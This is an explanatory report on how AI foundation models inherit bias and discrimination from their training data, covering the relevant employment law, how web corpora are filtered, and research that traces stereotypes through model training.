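# Bias and Discrimination That AI Models Inherit from Their Training Data, and Why the Risk Is Placed at the Foundation Model

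## What do "foundation model", "bias" and "discrimination" mean here?

AI models learn from things people have written, drawn and photographed. This material contains slurs and stereotypes, covers some groups far more fully than others, and describes workplaces that long kept many people out. A model can absorb these patterns, which can then put people at a disadvantage when a company uses the model to sort job applications or help doctors. Much of the debate about this inherited bias now concerns foundation models. One developer trains a foundation model and many other organisations use it, so a single flaw could appear in many places.

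### From corpus to application

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in a Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They defined it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and others build on it. Their examples included two early language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3. The models behind today's chatbots are also foundation models. EU law has a near-equivalent term, "general-purpose AI model".

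Suppose two companies use the same language model. A logistics company uses it to read résumés and score applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. A company that runs clinics uses it to summarize patients' notes, so that a doctor can read one paragraph instead of twenty pages. Neither company built the model or knows anything about the other's business.

A foundation model learns from a corpus, a collection of text (for an image model, pictures with captions). Developers gather most of it from the web and add books, articles and computer code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a passage and predicts the next word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more probable. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text.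 BERT learned from a variant, filling gaps inside sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts", an example from Bommasani and colleagues. The corpus can be so large because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. This also means that nobody decides what the model should learn about nurses, Nigeria or wheelchair users, and the weights retain whatever regularities improve the predictions.

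After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on instructions paired with good answers and on ratings of which of two answers is better. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including its refusal to insult people. The result is still a general model, and both companies receive the same one.

Each of them now has to fit it to a task, a step called adaptation. The logistics company uses prompting. It writes out the job description and a scoring scale and places them in front of every résumé, which leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers were surprised that this works at all. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, could take up a task from a description alone, though Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had trained it to do so. The clinic company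 uses fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It continues the training on a few thousand notes with summaries that doctors wrote.

The application is the model plus everything the company puts around it: the prompt, the software that feeds in the documents, and the rule for acting on the output. If the logistics company interviews everyone who scores seven or more, that cut-off is part of the application. If the company raises it to eight, applicants who scored seven no longer get interviews, even though the model and the scores haven't changed.

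Fifteen years ago a supplier would have built the logistics company a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into fixed categories, here "interview" and "reject". The supplier would have collected the company's past applications, marked each with its outcome, had experts choose the relevant features, such as years of experience, and trained the program only on those records. If past managers had favoured men, the program could well have learned to do the same, but the flaw would have stayed in that one product. Other people would have built the clinics' software from other data, and it would have had different flaws. With a foundation model, the two companies start from the same weights. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2021 that almost all the best language-processing systems were already adapted from a few such models. They saw this as both a source of great leverage and a liability,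 because improvements and flaws in a model can spread to every system built on it.

### Three things that go by the name of bias

In this field the word "bias" covers at least three things, and researchers measure each of them differently.

One kind of bias is a learned association. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. In some well-known embeddings, names common among African Americans are closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans are. Such an association is inside the model and may or may not affect anybody.

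Another is unequal accuracy, where a system makes more mistakes for one group than for another. Bommasani and colleagues cite speech recognition that does worse on African American English, and software that processes clinical notes less reliably for patients from racial minorities. At the clinics, the summary might leave out a symptom more often when the patient described it in halting English.

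Then there are unequal decisions, where one group gets the interview, the loan or the hospital bed less often.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model may associate "nurse" with women and still give equally qualified male and female nurses the same score. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, 50 of them qualified in each group, and a screener judges 90 of every 100 correctly. In one group, all ten mistakes let unqualified people through, so 60 advance to an interview. In the other, all ten turn qualified people away, so 40 advance. The screener is equally accurate for both groups, but 50% more people advance from the first. Unequal decisions also don't prove that the screener made a mistake. If a job requires a forklift licence and fewer applicants in one group hold one, a perfectly accurate screener will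 pass fewer of them. Measuring its accuracy doesn't show whether the requirement is fair.

Harms also differ in kind. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses a distinction from earlier work between allocational and representational harms. A system does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. It does representational harm when it portrays a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. A rejected applicant at the logistics company may have suffered allocational harm. A clinic summary that changes "reports severe pain" to "complains of pain", mainly for Black patients, does representational harm, and this may lead to allocational harm if the doctor then prescribes less.

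Unequal accuracy is hard to classify in this scheme. Blodgett and colleagues count it among the representational harms, whereas Bommasani and colleagues list it separately and point out that it can become more harmful when a program is put to a new use. For example, people whose speech a program transcribes badly are harmed little when it runs a voice assistant, but much more when employers use it to conduct interviews.

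Blodgett and colleagues complained more broadly that researchers often do not say what they mean by bias. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology. About a sixth gave only a vague reason for the work or none at all, and about a third showed no evident moral concern, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. Papers treated three quite different findings as self-evident "racial bias": the unpleasant associations in the embeddings, programs that rated the emotion in a sentence differently when the name in it changed, and filters that scored tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The third finding concerns the people who write a text, while the first two concern the people it mentions.

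The mismatch between aims and methods is more troubling. Thirty of the papers gave unfair allocation as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The papers repeatedly predicted that biased embeddings would distort résumé filtering, usually without measuring a résumé filter. A good part of the early literature therefore assumed, without testing, that a skewed model would harm applicants.

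The ten-year literature review *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) found that the field's conceptions of bias were still narrow and centred on gender. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), a paper on language models as gatekeepers in academic life, warns, based on the research it surveys, that a test for bias has to fit the particular use. Measures taken on single predictions can miss disparities that appear when the outputs are used to rank people for something scarce.

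### Discrimination and the four-fifths rule

"Discrimination" has a firmer meaning, at least in law. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and there are two ways to break it. Disparate treatment, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins explains it, is intentional: an employer treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact concerns effects. A practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group, and it can be unlawful even if nobody meant it to. (European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.)

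The second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. In 1991 Congress wrote a version of the test into the statute, which now has three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

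"Adverse impact" means a markedly lower selection rate for one group under a rule that does not mention the group. If the logistics company instructs the model to prefer men, that is disparate treatment. If the prompt says nothing about sex but marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and this screens out many women who left work to raise children, that is an adverse impact the company has to explain. A model that lowers its score when only the name on the résumé changes is harder to classify. It treats two people differently in the ordinary sense, though perhaps nobody at the company intended it or knew about it.

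Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, notes that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the disparate-impact provisions cover these tools. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) took the same view and added that an employer could often be liable for a tool designed by an outside vendor.

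How much lower must a selection rate be before it counts? Federal guidelines of 1978 gave a rule of thumb. Divide the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result, the impact ratio, is below four-fifths, the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. Say 200 men and 200 women apply to the logistics company, and it interviews 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The rates are 50% and 30%, so

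impact ratio = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6,

which is below 0.8.

The ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. If five of ten men and three of ten women get interviews, the ratio is the same 0.6, but chance could easily produce a difference of two people. If 20,000 men and 20,000 women apply and 50% of the men and 45% of the women get interviews, the ratio is 0.9, well above the threshold, yet 1,000 fewer women have an interview and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The guidelines that the EEOC (2024) still had in force allowed for both situations. A large gap might not count if it rested on small numbers, and a small one might count if it was both statistically and practically significant. The second exception matters for AI screeners, which can process thousands of applications.

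The rule has since lost its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the commission, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that they attach liability to unequal effects alone and so press employers to make decisions by race. In December the commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to the human-resources association SHRM's notice *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The statute remains, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had pointed out in July that disparate-impact liability would survive even if the guidelines did not. The impact ratio is still a useful way to describe how unequally a screener selects.

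### Intrinsic bias and extrinsic harm

Résumé scores and interview rates describe an application. To discuss the model underneath, Bommasani and colleagues introduced the terms "intrinsic bias" and "extrinsic harm". Intrinsic bias is a property of the foundation model, which researchers can measure before anyone adapts the model to a task. The model may stereotype people, it may handle a group badly because it was trained on too little data about them, or it may treat one group's outlook as the default. Bommasani and colleagues call these biases latent because they hurt no one until somebody builds something with the model. Extrinsic harm is what people suffer in a particular application, such as a lost interview, a misleading summary or an insult from a chatbot.

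They describe intrinsic bias as only one source of extrinsic harm. Adaptation can also introduce bias, for instance through the examples a company uses for fine-tuning or the people who label them. They therefore call tracing a harm to its source "both crucial and challenging". They still expected the foundation model to account for much of the harm, because most of an application's behavior comes from the model and adaptation usually changes it little.

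The claim to be tested is this expectation that the risk of discrimination belongs mainly to the foundation model and that the applications inherit it. For this to hold, the corpus must favour some groups over others, pretraining must carry that skew into the weights, and post-training must leave it there. The skew must then persist despite the logistics company's prompt, change who gets an interview, and matter more than the company's own job description and cut-off of seven. The clinics make the test stricter, because a fault that belongs to the model should also appear in some form in their summaries.

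## How do training collections come to favour some groups over others?

Most text corpora start as a crawl of the web, where some groups have written far more than others. The developer keeps the pages in the languages it wants, deletes those it considers poor or offensive, removes duplicates and sometimes adds text written by another model. The filtering removes different groups' pages at different rates.

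### Who writes the web, and in which languages

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to work out who had made each site. Organisations ran three-quarters of the sites. Most of the sites that named a place were American or British, and most of the individuals who ran sites worked in creative and media jobs.

Training texts also mention some groups more often than others. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rebuilt BERT's corpus from Wikipedia and online books and counted the terms for different groups. Male terms made up 1.83% of the text and female terms 1.30%. Christian terms were more than twice as common as Muslim ones.

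To build a training collection, developers usually take a snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rather than crawl the web themselves. Google researchers made one well-known corpus, C4, from its April 2019 snapshot. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) checked where a sample of 175,000 C4 pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably overstate the gap, since many sites rent servers abroad.

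The choice of language also favours some groups over others. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an English corpus whose developers discarded about half of all crawled documents for not being in English. Corpora for other languages are small. According to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), the English FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while its multilingual companion, FineWeb2, has 35 billion words of Romanian, several hundred times less.

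Programs that identify a page's language make mistakes. C4 includes only pages that one such program rated at least 99% likely to be English. Lucy and colleagues found that these programs can drop English pages from countries where people mainly speak another language, because they treat each page as having only one language.

Filtering rules tuned on English can also damage the data in other languages. When adapting its filters, *FineWeb2* (2025) rejected some settings because a single filter would have deleted over 75% of the data in at least one language, or would have deleted nothing. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scored Somali pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, and acknowledges that this marks down news reports full of Somali names. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, notes that multilingual web corpora remain vulnerable to language-identification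 errors, and argues that people who know the language have to write the tests.

### What the filters delete

C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which a search engine had used to keep obscenities out of its suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this blocklist, using a classifier that estimates a text's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They also grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while others concerned medicine, law or politics. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

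The successors of C4 have done little better since 2021. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open corpora for African American Language. The highest share of documents was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which is only lightly filtered. In the original RedPajama it was 0.007%. The paper also found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove samples of African American Language than samples of White mainstream English.

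Even those tiny shares are overestimates. Three native speakers of the dialect read a sample from C4 and recognised the dialect in only 23% of the texts the classifier was surest about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% probably includes such pages too. Of the C4 texts that did have features of the dialect, the readers thought 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating it in advertisements. The readers also judged that about a quarter reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly agreed on which ones. The blocklist had lowered that proportion.

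People who make blocklists know that they also remove harmless material. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking whole websites, many of them known to be harmless, because the priority was to catch the harmful ones.

"Quality" filters can favour some groups more subtly. Developers typically train a classifier to tell Wikipedia articles or books from random web pages, then keep the pages that look more like the articles or books. Other filters use fixed rules about length, repetition and symbols. Lucy and colleagues ran ten quality and language filters on the websites in their study and found that some of the quality classifiers in effect select by topic. One set of rules, from DeepMind's model Gopher, removed 47% of the pages in a cluster about fashion and women but 19% of those about law. The same rules produced much smaller differences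 by region, removing 26% of Northern European pages and 31% of East Asian ones.

A newer method uses one language model to select training data for another. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the makers of FineWeb-Edu had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of the share. Presumably nobody intended this, but pages that resemble a textbook are seldom in dialect.

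### Captions and synthetic text

The captions in an image corpus are usually alt-text, the descriptions that web pages supply for people who cannot see the pictures. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) explains that alt-text is poor material because 22.1% of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites have none, and site owners often write it to attract search engines. Builders of image corpora therefore keep only the pairs in which text and picture seem to match. They usually score the match with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs it never released.

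Hong and colleagues tested this filter on a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, of which it keeps the top 30%. It was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the pool, so the filter widened an existing gap.

LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million pairs, went through the same kind of filter. In *Multimodal datasets*, an early audit of the collection, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) found pornography, racist slurs and what they called malign stereotypes. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech detector over 3.2 million LAION-400M captions and 12.8 million from its successor, which has two billion pairs. Hateful captions were under 1% of both samples, but their share was nearly 12% higher in the one from the larger collection. LAION's builders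 had also loosened the CLIP threshold for that collection, so its size may not be the cause.

Both audits relied on samples. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, went through every image they could still download and used classifiers to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of about 200 million people. About 42% were men and 35% women. White people were the largest ethnic group, four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest, though for over half of the people the classifier could not tell. The team then picked out the images whose captions contained any of 63 words to do with crime, and compared the people in them with the collection as a whole:

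| Group | Share in crime-captioned images, relative to overall share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Ethnicity is hard to judge from a photograph. On a check sample, human labellers agreed with each other only moderately, and the classifier agreed with them almost as much. Errors of that size could shift these percentages, but they can hardly explain a tripling.

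Training corpora also contain machine-generated text, some of it included by accident. Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website, and over a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so most of those are probably machine translations. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, for instance by having a model rewrite low-quality documents instead of discarding them. Such text carries the assumptions of the model that wrote it. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés in June 2024, covering 54 occupations, under male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. Training another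 model on such résumés would teach it that women are younger and less experienced than men.

### Three different faults

All this can leave a corpus with three different faults, which call for different responses.

A collection may favour some groups by leaving others out. The clearest case is in biomedical data rather than text, and researchers now train foundation models of genes and cells on such data. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) reports that people of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to disease, but only 16% of the world's population. Per head, they are about 19 times as likely to be in the data as everyone else. The effects are already visible in older tools. Doctors have to dose the blood thinner warfarin precisely, and the genetic variants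 that explain much of the difference in dose among Europeans explain considerably less among patients of African descent. Scores that estimate a person's inherited risk of disease also become less accurate the more that person differs genetically from the people studied.

Often nobody can tell how large the gap between groups is. Rosen-Zvi and colleagues searched 4,719 abstracts of studies that measure genes, proteins and similar molecules in bulk, and 2.7% mentioned ancestry or ethnicity. Some papers will mention it only in the main text, so the true rate is higher. But the largest collection of single-cell data also comes mainly from adults of European or unknown ethnicity.

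A group may also be present in large numbers but described in a stereotyped way. To show this, one needs a record of what the group is really like, and most audits have none. Guilbeault and colleagues found one in age. They gathered about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For the largest part they searched Google for 3,495 occupations and social roles and had three people judge the sex and age of each face. Women looked younger than men on every platform. The US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. In production and in services, women were the older group in every census year examined, yet in Google's images they were the younger. (The comparison is by industry because the census does not publish age and sex together for single occupations.)

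The same association appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019, the more strongly a role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues do not establish its source, though they mention that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male. Filtering may strengthen the association because CLIP tends to exclude older women and younger men, whose inclusion would weaken it.

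In an experiment with 459 Americans, they also found that people who had just looked up a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed that workers in it were 5.5 years younger on average than people who had looked up a picture of a man did. When ChatGPT scored the résumés it had written, it rated older men highest, although it rated young women above young men.

The remaining fault is that the corpus accurately records an unequal world. Guilbeault and colleagues also used the true birth dates of film and television celebrities, and found that the women on IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. This gap reflects whom the industry casts and promotes, rather than errors in judging age from faces, so even a perfect sample of the pictures would show it.

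More data cannot remove such a gap. Say 80% of warehouse supervisors are men, and a crawler is equally likely to pick up any supervisor's online profile. With *n* profiles, chance typically moves the share of men by

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ *n*),

which is 1.3 percentage points for a thousand profiles and 0.04 for a million. The larger the corpus, the closer it gets to 80%. Sampling error is the difference between the sample and the world, and here there is almost none left to correct.

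Now suppose the crawler picks up women's profiles half as often as men's. Men then make up 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, of the profiles collected, and crawling more in the same way won't correct this. A better crawler would collect the missing women's profiles and bring the share of men back to the true 80%. To get below 80%, for instance by rebalancing the corpus, someone has to decide that it should depart from the facts and by how much.

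Whether that is desirable depends on the use, but the developer prepares one corpus for different uses. If someone asks a model what share of supervisors are men, 80% is the right answer. If the logistics company has the model score a woman's application, that figure should not affect the score.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly everything above comes from corpora that anyone can download, but the leading developers do not publish theirs. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, and Birhane and colleagues could not examine the data behind Google's image models. Lucy and colleagues found that when developers do describe their filters, the descriptions are sometimes too vague for others to reproduce them. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, say this secrecy is a main reason why so little research traces a model's bias back to its data. They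 trained a small model on 37 novels so that they knew exactly what was in its training data.

So nobody outside these companies can say how much African American English or Nigerian news their models learned from, which words got a page filtered out, or how much of the text came from another model. The open corpora are a reasonable guide because several imitate commercial ones and both draw on Common Crawl. For example, filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. But a company may have fixed the faults that auditors found in C4, or introduced new ones.

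Even public collections become harder to check over time. LAION distributes links to images rather than the images themselves, and by September 2022 more than 9% of the links in LAION-400M no longer worked.

The logistics company is in a weaker position than any of these auditors. It can replace the name on a résumé and see whether the score changes, but it cannot find out whether the corpus caused the change.

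## How does a model learn bias from its training data?

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that its predictions fit the corpus as closely as possible. If "she" follows sentences about nurses more often than "he" does, a model that gives both words the same probability there predicts worse than it could, so further training makes "she" more likely than "he".

### Why the best prediction copies the skew

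Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The nurse picked up the chart because", and the next word is "she" in 80% of them and "he" in the other 20%. The training software scores each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the remainder, its average loss is

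loss = −0.8 log₂ *q* − 0.2 log₂ (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.5 the loss is 1. At 0.8 it reaches its minimum, 0.72. At 0.99 it rises to 1.34, because the model is badly wrong whenever "he" comes up. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 0.8 from either side. The loss is the same whether the 80% reflects a fact about nurses or a habit of the people who write about them.

Few sentences occur twice in a corpus, so a model can't count each one separately. Because it uses the same weights for all of them, what it learns from one sentence about a nurse affects its predictions for others, including sentences nobody has written before.

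So far the model only reproduces the skew, but the software around it still has to turn probabilities into words. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, about 80 of 100 nurses will be "she", whereas if it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will be. An intermediate setting, such as squaring the two probabilities and rescaling them, turns 80% into 94%. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so this kind of amplification comes from how someone uses the model.

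The same thing can happen when a model must choose one label. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a 2017 finding that models labeling objects and actions in photographs showed more gender bias than the photographs they had learned from.

### Counting which words occur together

To compare a model's associations with its corpus, researchers need a way to measure association in text. Raw counts can mislead, because a common word turns up near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

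PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ P(*u*, *v*) ÷ (P(*u*) × P(*v*)) ].

Here P(*u*, *v*) is the share of windows, or short stretches of text, that contain both words. A PMI of zero means the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles that frequency relative to chance.

Take an invented corpus of 1,000,000 windows. "Nurse" occurs in 1,000 of them, "she" in 200,000 and "he" in 300,000. By chance, "nurse" would share 200 windows with "she" and 300 with "he". In fact it shares 400 with "she" and 100 with "he", so

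PMI(nurse, she) = log₂ (400 ÷ 200) = 1

PMI(nurse, he) = log₂ (100 ÷ 300) ≈ −1.58.

If no window contains both pronouns, "she" accounts for 400 of the 500 pronoun windows, or 80%, as in the earlier example. The PMI scores show a stronger association, with a sixfold difference instead of a fourfold one, because "he" is more common than "she" in this corpus. PMI and the raw counts can even favor different pronouns. If "surgeon" also occurred in 1,000 windows and shared 240 with "she" and 260 with "he", its PMI would be higher for "she", but "he" would still be a model's best prediction.

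### Prejudice in word embeddings

Much of the research on learned associations goes back to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). *Science* published the study in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings computed from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. They adapted a long-used psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts, since people are quicker when they already associate the two. In place of reaction time, they used the similarity between two words' embeddings. For each flower and insect name, they took its average similarity to a list of pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to a list of unpleasant ones. They then divided the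 difference between the flower and insect averages by the standard deviation across all the names. The largest possible result is 2.

The embeddings associated flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, by 1.50 on this scale. They also associated European American names with pleasantness more strongly than African American names, by a nearly as large 1.41. They linked male names with careers and female names with family, at 1.81. The team notes that these figures can't be compared with the human ones, because the human test measures differences among people and this one measures differences among words.

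The embeddings had also picked up plain facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's link with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in US labour statistics. The same procedure had absorbed both these facts and the racial prejudice, and no one can tell them apart from the numbers alone. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that people can recognise a prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so no purely algorithmic method can remove it.

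They also tested names from a field experiment in which employers invited applicants with European American names to interview 50% more often than applicants with identical résumés and African American names. The embeddings placed the European American names closer to pleasant words, and the team treated this as the equivalent of an interview invitation, although no program had read a résumé. Blodgett and colleagues later found the same leap from embeddings to hiring throughout the field.

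GloVe may also strengthen the associations it learns. It compresses a very large table of word counts into 300 numbers per word, and earlier pilot work with the raw counts gave much weaker results. Measuring how closely a model follows its data requires comparing it with the corpus itself, whereas this study compared GloVe with psychological tests and government statistics.

### From captions to pictures

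Girrbach and colleagues made that comparison for images, using their labels for the people in LAION-400M. CLIP represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, and training makes each picture's numbers more similar to its caption's. A caption belongs to the whole picture, and only 17% of the pictures with people show both men and women. When "nurse" appears in a caption, the picture usually shows only one sex, and the word can become linked to that sex.

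The team took 2,261 words for occupations and social roles. For each word, they found pictures that had it in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then tested whether CLIP's numbers for the word were more similar to its numbers for pictures of women or of men. The share in the data accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations (the R² of a straight-line fit). The figure varied with the pictures used for the test and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself.

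They also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. They asked for "A picture of a" followed by each word, kept the results that showed one person of recognisable sex, and counted the women. LAION-400M accounted for 63% of the variation between words in one version and 64% in the other. But Stable Diffusion was trained on other LAION collections, so the team had to assume that these resembled LAION-400M.

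These percentages are R² values, which measure how well the points fit a line, whatever its slope. They don't measure the portion of the bias that the data caused. A generator that turned 60% women into 70%, and 70% into 90%, would score 100% while doubling every imbalance. So the result shows that words with more women in the data also have more women in the model's output, but not whether the model exaggerates the imbalance. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that part of the unexplained variation comes from indirect links, where a word is associated with women only through other words that appear beside it.

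They could not reach a conclusion about race because too few of the pictures with these words in their captions showed people who were not white.

### Following language models through training

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Most belonged to OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public checkpoints and training data. The largest model had 13 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3, so the results may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

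Bias was measured with two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. In one pair, the first sentence says Italy is full of "lazy" people and the second says "diligent" people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no bias overall.

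In OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights, the CrowS-Pairs score rose very early:

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% |
| After post-training | 100% | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues report that the model acquired its bias in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. After that, the model kept getting better at language, but its bias score hardly changed. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing among) fell from 6.6 to 4.8 by the end of pretraining. They attribute the early bias to stereotypes being frequent word patterns, which a model has to learn before it can produce fluent text.

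To test this, they calculated PMI in samples of the models' training corpora. For each pair of sentences, they counted how often the word for the group appeared within 40 words of each description, such as "Italy" near "lazy" and near "diligent". They then checked whether the models favoured the stereotype more strongly where the corpus did, controlling for sentence length and word frequency. Untrained models showed no such relationship. From training step 2,000 it was consistently positive in both model families and on both benchmarks, and in OLMo 2 1B it lasted through post-training. The relationship is real but may be weak, because with benchmarks of around 2,000 examples, even a correlation of about 0.05 is statistically significant.

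The training corpus doesn't fully determine a model's bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models trained on the same corpus, but with different random starting weights and the texts in a different order. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged only from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores on stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has just 72 pairs, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only 14 pairs.

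They also compared 25 models of about a billion weights that differed only in their training data. Removing Reddit, the discussion site, from a corpus called Dolma 1.7 had mixed effects on bias. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions, and the overall CrowS-Pairs score barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.3%. Removing any of the sources they tested raised the score for physical appearance.

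Mixing and filtering corpora also gave inconsistent results. A model trained on three parts DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus, to one part Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, while models trained on each corpus alone scored 61.9% and 61.0%. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Each CrowS-Pairs score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.4 points, so some of these differences are probably noise.

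When only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline was kept, as rated by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, a change too large to dismiss. According to figures from Deas and colleagues, using the same classifier on FineWeb cut the share of African American Language to about a thirtieth of its previous level. A filter can evidently improve a model's stereotype score while removing most of a group's language from the training data.

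### Can the two benchmarks be trusted?

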